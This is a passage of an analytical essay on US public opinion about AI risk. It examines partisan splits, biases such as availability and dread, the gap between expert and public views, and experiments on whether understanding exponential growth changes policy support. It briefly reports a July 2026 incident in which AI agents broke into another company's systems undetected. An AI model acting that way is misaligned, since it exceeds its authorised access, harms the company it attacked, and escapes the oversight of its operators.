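Two years later, American voters had divided by party. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Trump had posted his "hoax" messages on 14 September, ten days before the interviews began, but that timing doesn't by itself show that he caused the 22-point gap.

But the parties had changed places before that. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life:

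| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Most of the change in concern about AI since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, among whom it rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. It hardly changed among moderates in either party. Democrats have also become more likely than Republicans to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans expected this. By June 2026, 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans did.

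A daily survey dates the switch more precisely. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the results of asking 11 new people a day, since April 2024, whether they support further development of AI. The respondents are online volunteers, so their levels of support may not match the country's, but the trend is informative. Republican support rose above Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people's support for a powerful technology may depend on how much power their own party has.

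Trump's posts may have widened the partisan gap on the most extreme risks. In a Fox News poll that ended on 2 March 2026, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters (*Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 2026). The Pulse of NH reports that in October, only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The polls asked different questions, so they don't show whether Republican opinion reversed. A person can be very concerned about losing control to machines without thinking that humanity is likely to die out. Measuring the effect of the posts would require asking the same question shortly before and after 14 September.

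Many Republicans did not adopt the president's view. Two weeks after he dismissed the danger of AI, a majority of Republicans said in an AP-NORC poll that it was moving too fast.

Republicans and Democrats are also closer on policy than on the pace of AI. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (2026) describes an AI Policy Institute survey in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats backed a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, about two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with almost no difference between the parties. Politicians may also have agreed at first. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support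 from both parties for early AI policy and attributes it partly to a lack of established party cues. It also lists disagreement over policy tools among the things that could end such agreement, and solution aversion would apply there.

### Other reasons for a party gap

Democrats and Republicans can disagree about AI without either side reasoning badly, because they may care about different consequences. In the October poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. AP-NORC found that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to environmental harm. A Democrat and a Republican could agree on every fact about data centers and still differ on whether to build them more slowly. Defense One (2023) describes a study of press coverage that found liberal-leaning outlets more averse to AI, mainly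 because they worried more that it would magnify social biases.

Trust can produce a gap too. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center (2025). It makes sense for people to worry less if they believe the government will step in when AI becomes dangerous. This could also explain Jones's finding, because the people who would step in changed when Trump took office.

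Voters take cues from leaders. Few have time to study AI safety, so a voter who has found a politician reliable on other subjects may reasonably give some weight to his opinion on this one. Her trust may be misplaced, but that is different from wanting a conclusion to be true. She would be protecting her identity if she knew of good evidence against his position and dismissed it because accepting it would set her apart from her friends. A poll that records only her party and her answer cannot distinguish trust in a politician from identity protection.

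### Changing who gives the warning

Researchers could measure the effect of party cues by showing everyone the same warning about AI and varying the party of the person who gives it. No published experiment appears to have done this, although several come close.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* compared reactions to statements by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, Pope Leo XIV and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. People agreed more with Hawley and the Pope than with Andreessen. But the three had said different things, so the result could be due to the message, the messenger or both. In another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people read about candidates who had used AI deceptively, and the researchers varied the candidates' party (Democratic or Republican). That design tests whether people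 excuse their own side's misuse of AI, not whether they believe its warnings.

Evidence from trade policy suggests that the messenger's party could matter a good deal. Ma and Miles (2025) varied which parties supported a hypothetical free trade agreement, and found that support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. But a warning about AI is a claim about facts, and people may be less willing to follow their party on facts than on policy.

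Researchers can also vary which part of their identity people have in mind. A registered experiment called *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, scheduled for 21 August to 1 November 2026, asks some participants to reflect on their economic identity. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. If their choices depend on which identity they were thinking about, that would be more direct evidence that identity affects their priorities than any party gap in a poll.

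### My job and everybody else's

Many people expect AI to destroy jobs, but fewer worry about losing their own. In a November 2025 Fox News poll, reported in *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025), 58% of voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and 10% expected the opposite. Among employed voters, 3 in 10 were extremely or very concerned that AI put their own jobs at risk. That figure may be too high, because the article also reports that very liberal voters were the most worried, at 26%, with other groups at 24% or less, and the overall share can't exceed that of every group.

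The same pattern appears in views of AI's wider effects. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps. Asked about their own lives, 30% said it hurts, 26% said it helps and 43% saw no difference. Similarly, in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about two-thirds of people who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but none of the statements significantly changed what people thought of their own chance of losing work.

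This could be the optimism Meikle cites, the assumption that misfortune happens to other people, but the two answers do not contradict each other. Suppose everybody knows that AI will eliminate one job in ten within five years. All workers would tell a pollster that AI will destroy jobs. If they all faced the same risk, each would also put their own chance of losing work at 10%, and few would call themselves very concerned about that.

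A proper test would compare the share of all workers that workers expect to lose their jobs with the average chance they give of losing their own. If they expect 20% of all workers to lose their jobs but on average put their own chance at 5%, the two figures cannot both be right, though either could be the mistaken one. A nurse, for example, could be right about her own job because she knows which parts of it a machine could do, but too gloomy about accountants' jobs because she may know about their work only from headlines.

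The questions must also cover the same period and the same kind of loss. Pew asked about the next 20 years, and many of today's workers will have retired by the end of that period. A company can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, as calling job losses his main concern about AI. He fears for his own job and imagines driverless trucks running day and night on the interstate. A younger driver has more working years in which he could lose his job, so the same forecast should worry him more.

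Wording alone can close most of the gap. Scripps News' *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reports that 61% of registered voters worried about the impact AI could have on their jobs. That survey took place almost a year after the Fox News poll and used online volunteers, so either the date or the sample could account for some of the difference. But an "impact" on a job can also mean lower pay or duller work, and people may worry about those even if they feel sure they will keep the job.

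## Biases that could raise alarm

Even people without political loyalties or jobs at risk could overestimate the danger of AI. Exponential growth bias would make people too calm about AI, but psychologists have also described biases that would make them too worried. High concern in a poll does not show which kind of bias is stronger, because the poll does not record how people came to be concerned.

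### Four reasons to overrate a danger

The availability heuristic (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) can raise or lower fear. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots destroying the world may rate AI as more dangerous than someone who has just watched one about helpful machines. They add that people tend to believe claims they hear often. Repeated headlines about doom could therefore raise fear, and companies' repeated assurances that their products are safe could lower it. If availability drives worry about AI, the worry should rise and fall with the amount of news coverage. Worry based on evidence should change when something new happens, but hardly at all with a tenth article about the same event.

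Dread and unfamiliarity can also raise perceived risk. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated the risks of many activities and technologies. People saw the most risk in hazards they dreaded, which seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. They also distinguished familiar hazards from ones that were new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. Nuclear power was both dreaded and unfamiliar. College students ranked it the riskiest of 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. AI is probably both dreaded and unfamiliar too.

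Dreading a catastrophe is not always a mistake. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but someone may reasonably care more about preventing the second, because a society may never recover from losing so many people at once. They would be mistaken if dread made them think the chance was 1 in 10. To detect this bias, researchers need to ask people how likely they think a disaster is, as well as how much it worries them.

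The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge how risky something is by how one feels about it. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported that people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power tended to lower their estimates of its risks, although the text did not mention risks. Researchers could test this for AI by telling people how much time chatbots save office workers, then asking how likely AI is to help criminals break into a bank. If this information lowered their estimates, that would suggest they were judging risk by their feelings, because the time saved has no bearing on the break-in.

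Finally, people may prefer the status quo simply because it is the status quo. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this in 2006. Applied to AI, the test is to ask someone who opposes more capable systems whether systems *less* capable than today's would be an improvement. If she rejects both changes, she needs a reason to think the present level is best. She may have a good one, such as the disruption a change would cause or the difficulty of controlling a more capable system.

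The evidence that newness itself puts people off AI is mixed. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed a survey in which 70% of Americans accepted a role for AI in searching for financial crimes, while 73% said it should have no role in advising people about faith in God. A general preference for the status quo would not produce such different answers, so respondents were judging what AI would be used for.

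Young adults report using AI more than older people do, so their views help test whether unfamiliarity raises alarm. Semafor reports that nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, but CBS News (2026) found them somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses and suggested that familiarity might be the reason.

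### Why experts are more hopeful

If these biases mislead the public, people who know AI well should be less worried. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. They defined experts as people in the United States who had recently published or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences.

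| View of AI | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Will have a negative effect on the country over 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| Will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| Will have a positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |
| Very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| Very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
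| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country, but they worried as much about inaccurate information. Similar shares of both groups feared that the government would do too little to regulate AI, at 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public. If the public's gloom came from a general dislike of AI, the two groups should differ on every question.

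Much of the gap could come from different views of what AI can do. Only 19% of the public thought that AI would already drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 51% of experts. People who doubt that AI will be useful have less reason to expect it to benefit the country. Underestimating AI would then make people gloomier about it, contrary to the assumption behind the argument about complacency. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the public also thought major harm was more likely than the experts did.

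The experts may be biased too. They have built careers on AI, and 76% expected to benefit from it personally, compared with 24% of the public. Experts at companies were only slightly more optimistic than those at universities, with 63% and 55% expecting a positive effect on the country, which suggests that money doesn't explain their optimism. But the comparison can't rule out bias, because academics also depend on interest in AI for grants and students, and people who think a technology is harmful are less likely to study it. The two groups differed more over whether companies would develop AI responsibly. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39% of company experts.

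The expert sample also has weaknesses. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list took part, and of those who did, 74% were men and 40% were students. Male experts were much more likely than female experts to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% against 36%). If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%. That is still nearly three times the public's 17%, so the shortage of women explains little of the gap. The effect of the low response rate is unknown.

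The two groups may also have had different things in mind. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, but only a third of the public had. Both groups could be right about personal benefit, because a machine-learning researcher and a call-centre worker have different prospects. Even to answer the question about the country, people have to weigh cheaper medicine against lost jobs, and knowing how to train an AI system does not settle how much each should count. Although the gap strongly suggests that the public and experts expect different things from AI, it is weak evidence that the public is too alarmed.

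### Films about killer machines

Films are the most obvious way availability could affect opinions of AI. Yam told Wiblin that a "notable share" of people who described the risks of AI in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which machines turn on humans, but she gave no percentage. She thought films had prepared people to fear AI in a way they had not for other inventions, since she could not recall a film about a sinister smartphone.

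Mentioning a film does not show that it caused the fear. A person who has read about AI agents hacking a company may say "Terminator" because everybody will know what she means. Wiblin also pointed out that AI, unlike a smartphone, can pursue goals without a human watching every step, so the films and the worry may both come from what AI could do. The main risk people described, that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships, was also less like a film plot. One teacher worried that children would never develop their own curiosity.

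An experiment could measure the effect of films by showing some people *The Terminator* and others an unrelated thriller, then asking both groups how likely various AI disasters are. The film contains no evidence about real systems, so any difference between the groups would be bias. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

### Earlier technology panics

People who think the public is overreacting to AI often point to earlier fears that now look silly. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared these children to alcoholics. In the 18th century, critics worried that novels caused a reading mania that led to immoral behaviour.

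Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads and people begin to fear for a vulnerable group, usually children. Politicians take up the fear, sometimes for their own gain, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then attention has shifted to a newer technology.

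She criticizes how societies respond to technology, but her account does not show that all such fears are false. She argues that the cycle delays policies that would help people benefit from new technology. Other writers have used the same history to dismiss fear. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a think tank's podcast about social media, refers to "generations of fear mongers" when introducing her work. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project's website describes a similar cycle and concludes that "the tech apocalypse never arrives".

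One of that article's examples shows the weakness of this reasoning. In 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about robots and other new technologies. The article treats the fear as discredited because a follow-up eight years later was titled "Why the Future Still Needs Us a While Longer". But "a while longer" only postpones the danger, and eight years is a short time to test a warning about the coming century.

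Past false alarms are evidence about a new alarm only if the cases are alike. Orben's examples mostly concern the effects of media on children, but AI also poses other kinds of risk, such as breaking into computers. A list of panics also leaves out the warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. No list could include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be alive to write it.

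Even if every past warning about technology had been false, some risk would remain. Suppose ten technologies had each prompted a warning of disaster and none had come true. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of correct warnings and two to the total, which would give the eleventh warning a 1 in 12 chance of being right, or about 8%. That number is crude, and the rule assumes that the cases are alike. Still, few people would find 8% reassuring, and it is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

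People do not fear every new technology. Yam told Wiblin that in a 1999 Pew poll, 62% of people liked having access to so much information on the internet. Their complaints included slow connections, though some mentioned privacy. She was wary of comparing the internet then with AI now, because people chose to go online in 1999 but often cannot tell when they are dealing with AI.

### The security incidents of 2026

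The hacking attack of July 2026 is a harder case because it was both vivid and informative. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and, according to The Straits Times, neither company knew at first. Both availability bias and sound reasoning would make people more worried after such an event.

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies cannot control their agents. She puts the chance of an incident like this within a year at 40% if they cannot and 10% if they can. After the attack, she should use Bayes' rule to raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. If she then reads another article about the same attack and treats it as a second incident, she will reach 80%, and a third article will take her to 94%. Only the first increase is justified, because the later articles describe an attack she has already counted.

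Polls could help to separate the two if they asked the same questions before the incident, just after it and several months later.

| What to compare | If people updated soundly | If availability drove the change |
|---|---|---|
| Worries about AI | Rise mainly for hacking and loss of control | Rise for unrelated harms too, such as cheating at school |
| Concern after coverage fades | Stays higher | Falls back |
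| People whose views change most | Those who learned what happened | Those who saw the most coverage |

None of these patterns would be conclusive. Concern could reasonably fall if companies fixed the problem, or spread to other harms if people learned that the companies were careless.

The available polls fall well short of this. The Reuters/Ipsos series shows a small rise in negative views of AI between August and September, but that could be due to chance. August is also a poor baseline for the July attack, since the attack had already happened. It is a usable baseline only for the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown in September, and these came too close together for a monthly poll to separate their effects.

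Concern about AI and hacking was widespread a year before the attack. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of 1,509 adults were concerned in the summer of 2025, including 58% who were very or extremely concerned. They may have been thinking of criminals who use AI rather than AI acting alone. Still, the incidents cannot have created this worry, and with 85% already concerned, the total had little room to rise. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll also found that views of AI were already souring. After the incidents, Quinnipiac reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The 73% figure alone does not show whether concern rose sharply, slightly or not at all.

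### When each side calls the other biased

Each side can attribute the other's views to bias. People who see little danger can blame films and headlines for the public's fear, as those who talk of "fear mongers" do, while people who see great danger can say, as Meikle did, that others have their heads in the sand. Davies and Roy-Stang extend the charge to specialists, suggesting that developers may guard against the harms that first come to mind and overlook others, safety researchers may study risks that are easy to recall instead of more pressing ones, and policymakers may plan only for outcomes like those they already know.

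Such hypotheses are easy to produce. Davies and Roy-Stang note that researchers have named more than 200 biases, and they chose those they could plausibly link to AI. With a list that long, either side will find a bias to attribute to its opponents. One test Davies and Roy-Stang propose would ask people about their first, latest and other encounters with the idea of advanced AI, and check whether the first and latest best predict their current views. If so, the order in which people heard things would affect their views more than it should.

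Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined arguments about AI rather than the motives behind them. They used several AI language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion, paired optimists with pessimists, and looked for premises that could not both be true. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and only 11% values.

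The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that this history is no guide to a disaster from which people could not recover. This is also the main objection to reasoning from past panics.

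The study does not show that either side is free of bias. Koçak and colleagues analysed what podcast guests said in public, and a person who wants AI to be safe can express that wish as a confident forecast. These guests are also a poor sample of the public. But the results show that the two sides disagree about specific claims, and evidence could help to settle many of them in a way that calling an opponent biased cannot.

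A belief caused by bias can still be true. Suppose a man becomes afraid of a house fire after watching a film about one. The film contained no information about his house, so his fear is not evidence that the wiring is faulty or that it is sound, and an electrician still has to check. Similarly, if Americans would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear would not be evidence of danger or of safety. If Meikle could prove that exponential growth bias was the only reason people felt safe, he would also need separate evidence that they were not.

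## Whether beliefs about AI progress change policy support

The sixth premise is that people who are better informed about AI progress would support AI safety policy more. This may not hold, since people could learn exactly how fast AI is improving and still want the same laws. Meikle never asked his participants about policy, so the evidence has to come from other researchers. The most encouraging results are from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans who got help understanding exponential growth became more willing to accept restrictions.

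### Correcting growth bias in the pandemic

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast report two experiments they ran in the second half of March 2020. In one, Mechanical Turk participants guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each day of the past week. Some first read a warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a constant pace, when the number of patients was in fact doubling every three days. The warning partly corrected their misperception of the growth, and they supported social distancing more than the other participants (p = .019).

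But they also learned from the warning how fast the virus was spreading. They may have become more supportive because that fact alarmed them, not because they had stopped treating exponential growth as linear.

The other experiment avoided this problem by giving everybody the current number of cases and the doubling time. Participants then predicted the number of cases about two weeks ahead. One group estimated that number directly. The other group first made an estimate for every third day, so they only had to keep doubling. Their final estimates were 173% higher on average, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown (p = .024). Because both groups had the same facts, this is the best evidence that correcting exponential growth bias can itself change which policies people support.

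Lammers and colleagues report only p-values for the rise in support, so its size is unclear. In a large sample, even a tiny difference can have a low p-value. They also calculated that the higher estimates statistically accounted for the extra support. But they randomly assigned only the method of estimating, which might have raised support in another way. For example, writing down a series of growing numbers might make someone more anxious, whatever the last number is.

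Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the step-by-step experiment with 124 German politics students in November 2020. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the number on 9 April. If the doubling continued, the correct answer was 1.6 million. Students who were advised to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142% higher than the rest.

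These students also approved more of limits on social contact (p = .037). The differences were not significant for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or partly online teaching. Even if the advice had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 nearly a fifth of the time, so this is only modest confirmation. With a sample of 124, the study could also have missed real effects on the other three measures. Jäckle and Ettensperger re-examined the American data and concluded that 10–15% of participants had probably not read the questions properly or had clicked at random, which pushed the average estimates up.

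A large survey from the same spring found no such link between understanding and behaviour. In *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020) asked almost 7,000 people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States how long a disease would take to infect a city of a million if each infected person infected two more every day. Only 13% of Americans and 22% of Italians chose "three weeks", which the researchers counted as correct. Those who chose it were no more willing than others to take precautions such as avoiding crowds. Worry about the virus predicted willingness much better.

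Podkul and colleagues scored "three weeks" as the correct answer, but it is correct only if each person is infectious for a single day. If every infected person infects two more each day, the total triples daily and passes a million in about 13 days, so the right answer was "two weeks". This flaw probably does not explain the result, because willingness to take precautions mostly varied little among people who gave the other answers. A more important difference is that the study asked about personal precautions, and someone may wear a mask because the neighbours do, without any view on how the virus spreads.

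The experiments are better evidence of cause, but there are few of them. As of February 2022, Berg's systematic review of growth bias in infectious disease included only 11 experiments and one survey. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, teaching sometimes reduces the bias and sometimes has almost no effect. Correcting the bias can raise support for at least some restrictions.

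### The closest test with AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether reading that AI will arrive sooner changes people's views. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) gives the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast.

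According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text said that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also rated several policies, including universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

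Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job losses, and they did not raise support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and found them more concerned about technological unemployment than participants who had read none, but both wanted the same policies.

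The university's news story also says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious". This is hard to reconcile with the abstract and with the story's report that only the most distant date had a significant effect on worry.

The 2060 result does not show that distant threats worry people more than near ones. Worry could have risen by almost the same amount in all three groups, with the increase statistically significant in only one. To conclude that the date mattered, Menon and Zhang would need to find a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups.

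The sample was large enough to rule out big effects on policy support but not small ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. If half of the control group supported a policy, a comparison with one other group would usually detect a difference of eight percentage points but would miss a four-point difference more than half the time. Four points could matter in a close vote, but that would be a small effect from convincing people that their jobs had only two years left.

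### Why the forecasts had so little effect

Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a forecast of disruption by 2060 more credible than one of imminent disruption. People who read in March 2024 that AI could replace teachers and nurses by 2026 had good reason to doubt it, and with 2026 nearly over, AI has not replaced most of either. A forecast of earlier disruption is more frightening if true, but people may believe it less, and the two effects could cancel out. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not vary how credible the forecast was.

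Participants may also have held firm views before they started. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", but a belief can also stay the same because new information agrees with it. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years. A forecast of 2026 would have roughly matched that person's expectation, while a forecast of 2060 would have made AI seem less urgent. Researchers could separate stubbornness from agreement by first asking people when they expect AI, then comparing those told that experts expect it sooner than they do with those told that experts expect it later.

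A third possibility is that a short text was too weak to compete with everything else people had heard about AI. The forecasts did not meaningfully change when participants expected job losses. The experiment therefore shows that presenting the forecasts did little to change policy support, but it does not test the sixth premise, which concerns people whose beliefs have changed.

Even people who accepted an earlier date might have had no reason to change their policy views. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a strong proposal should not depend on every small change in the forecasts. Someone who thinks companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them can hold that view whether dangerous AI is four years away or forty. A new date would not change their support, and that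 would not mean they were complacent.

The policies in Menon and Zhang's study also addressed job loss rather than AI safety. A basic income and retraining would not prevent an AI system from escaping human control. Limits on automation come closer to a slowdown, but their purpose in the study was to protect work. Someone persuaded that AI will soon be dangerous might want mandatory testing but not retraining. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that urgency increases support for government action in general, but much weaker evidence about support for AI safety policy.

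People have also become more pessimistic about jobs since the survey. *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes The Economist's judgement that Americans have never been less optimistic about their long-term employment prospects in the history of polling. In one survey, respondents put their chance of losing their job within five years at 22% on average. More people might now believe a forecast that seemed far-fetched in March 2024, but they would also learn less from it because they would already have heard more of what it says.

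Accurate information can make people less worried. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment. Giving randomly chosen participants scientific findings on the likely effects of automation reduced concern, though the response depended on what people had believed beforehand. The argument about complacency depends on the facts being more alarming than people think. Where the best available research is more reassuring than public opinion, informing people should reduce their concern.

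### Why the virus was an easier case

Participants in the pandemic experiments learned how to work out the consequences of a growth rate, while Menon and Zhang gave their participants a date. This may partly explain why the results differed, but it was also much easier to change people's minds about policy on the virus.

By late March 2020, people had seen reports of deaths from COVID-19, and the next doubling in cases was only three days away. A participant who doubted the prediction could check the official count the following week. Forecasts about AI concern events that have never happened and may be decades off, so people have to decide whether to trust the forecaster.

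Trust also mattered for the virus. Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated its growth more than liberals did, and they linked this to President Trump's early remarks playing down the outbreak. But the correction used a published count of cases, and no such count is possible for future AI disasters.

Above all, social distancing slowed the growth of the virus itself. If each patient infects fewer people, cases double more slowly, and anyone who understands how much difference a few doublings make can see why it is worth acting early. A basic income would not slow AI down. The closest equivalent to social distancing would be a slowdown in AI development, but people who understand how AI is growing may still doubt that a slowdown would work, or fear that China would carry on.

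A better test of the sixth premise would copy the step-by-step experiment. All participants would read that the best AI system can do software tasks that take a person three hours, and that the length of these tasks has been doubling every four months. One group would guess the length after two years, and the other would work it out one doubling at a time, reaching 192 hours after six doublings. Researchers would then ask both groups how likely the trend was to continue, how worried they were, and whether they supported mandatory safety tests. No published experiment appears to have done this.

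### What predicts support for a slowdown or a ban

People who see more risk in AI want stricter policy. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1,100 American adults' answers to a Sentience Institute survey, conducted from May to July 2023 using online panels matched to the census. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

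The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the participant, people in the United States, and future generations. They measured support for a slowdown by combining answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. For bans, they combined answers about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for a slowdown and 4.7 for bans, somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

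The table shows how much support differed between people who were one standard deviation apart on each attitude but alike in the other attitudes and in characteristics such as age, education and politics. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between a typical person and the average, and the differences in support are also in standard deviations.

| Attitude | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
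|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 higher | 0.59 higher |
| Trust in government on AI | 0.16 higher | 0.12 higher |
| Trust in AI companies | 0.14 lower | No significant difference |
| Trust in AI systems | 0.18 lower | 0.16 lower |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of policy support. People who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for a slowdown and almost a point higher on support for bans. Age, income, politics and similar characteristics explained only 6–8% of the variation in support on their own. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

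Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people who have the same level of trust in companies and AI systems. Without that adjustment, people who said they trusted governments more were *less* likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), because most of them also trusted the companies and the technology. Of two people equally suspicious of OpenAI, the one who trusts government more will probably be keener on a slowdown. But a campaign that raised trust in all institutions could well reduce support for one.

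The measure of trust in government also included whether people thought governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the direct question about trust, the positive link shrank to 0.08 for both policies. Some of the original link may therefore reflect confidence that a law would work rather than trust in the people who would write it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Germans' support for legal limits on AI depended strongly on their political leanings and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. Someone who considered AI dangerous could still see no need for a new law if they thought existing laws were sufficient.

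### Why correlation leaves the cause open

Perceived risk may lead people to support a ban, but the same figures would appear if people who already wanted to restrain technology companies were more willing to believe that AI is dangerous. A third attitude could also produce both answers. For example, a person who dislikes the way computers have changed his work might agree that AI is harmful and that governments should slow it down, without basing either opinion on the other.

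The survey's format could also strengthen the link. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and agreeing raised the score on most of the risk and policy items. Bullock and colleagues reversed one of the slowdown statements, which reduces this problem, and a statistical check suggested the problem was not severe. They acknowledge that asking about everything in one survey could still have distorted the results, and that their data cannot establish causation.

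Experiments offer some evidence that fear of AI can increase support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, who found that presenting AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology. Those people are the best able to judge the claim, but their support rose in response to one particular way of describing AI.

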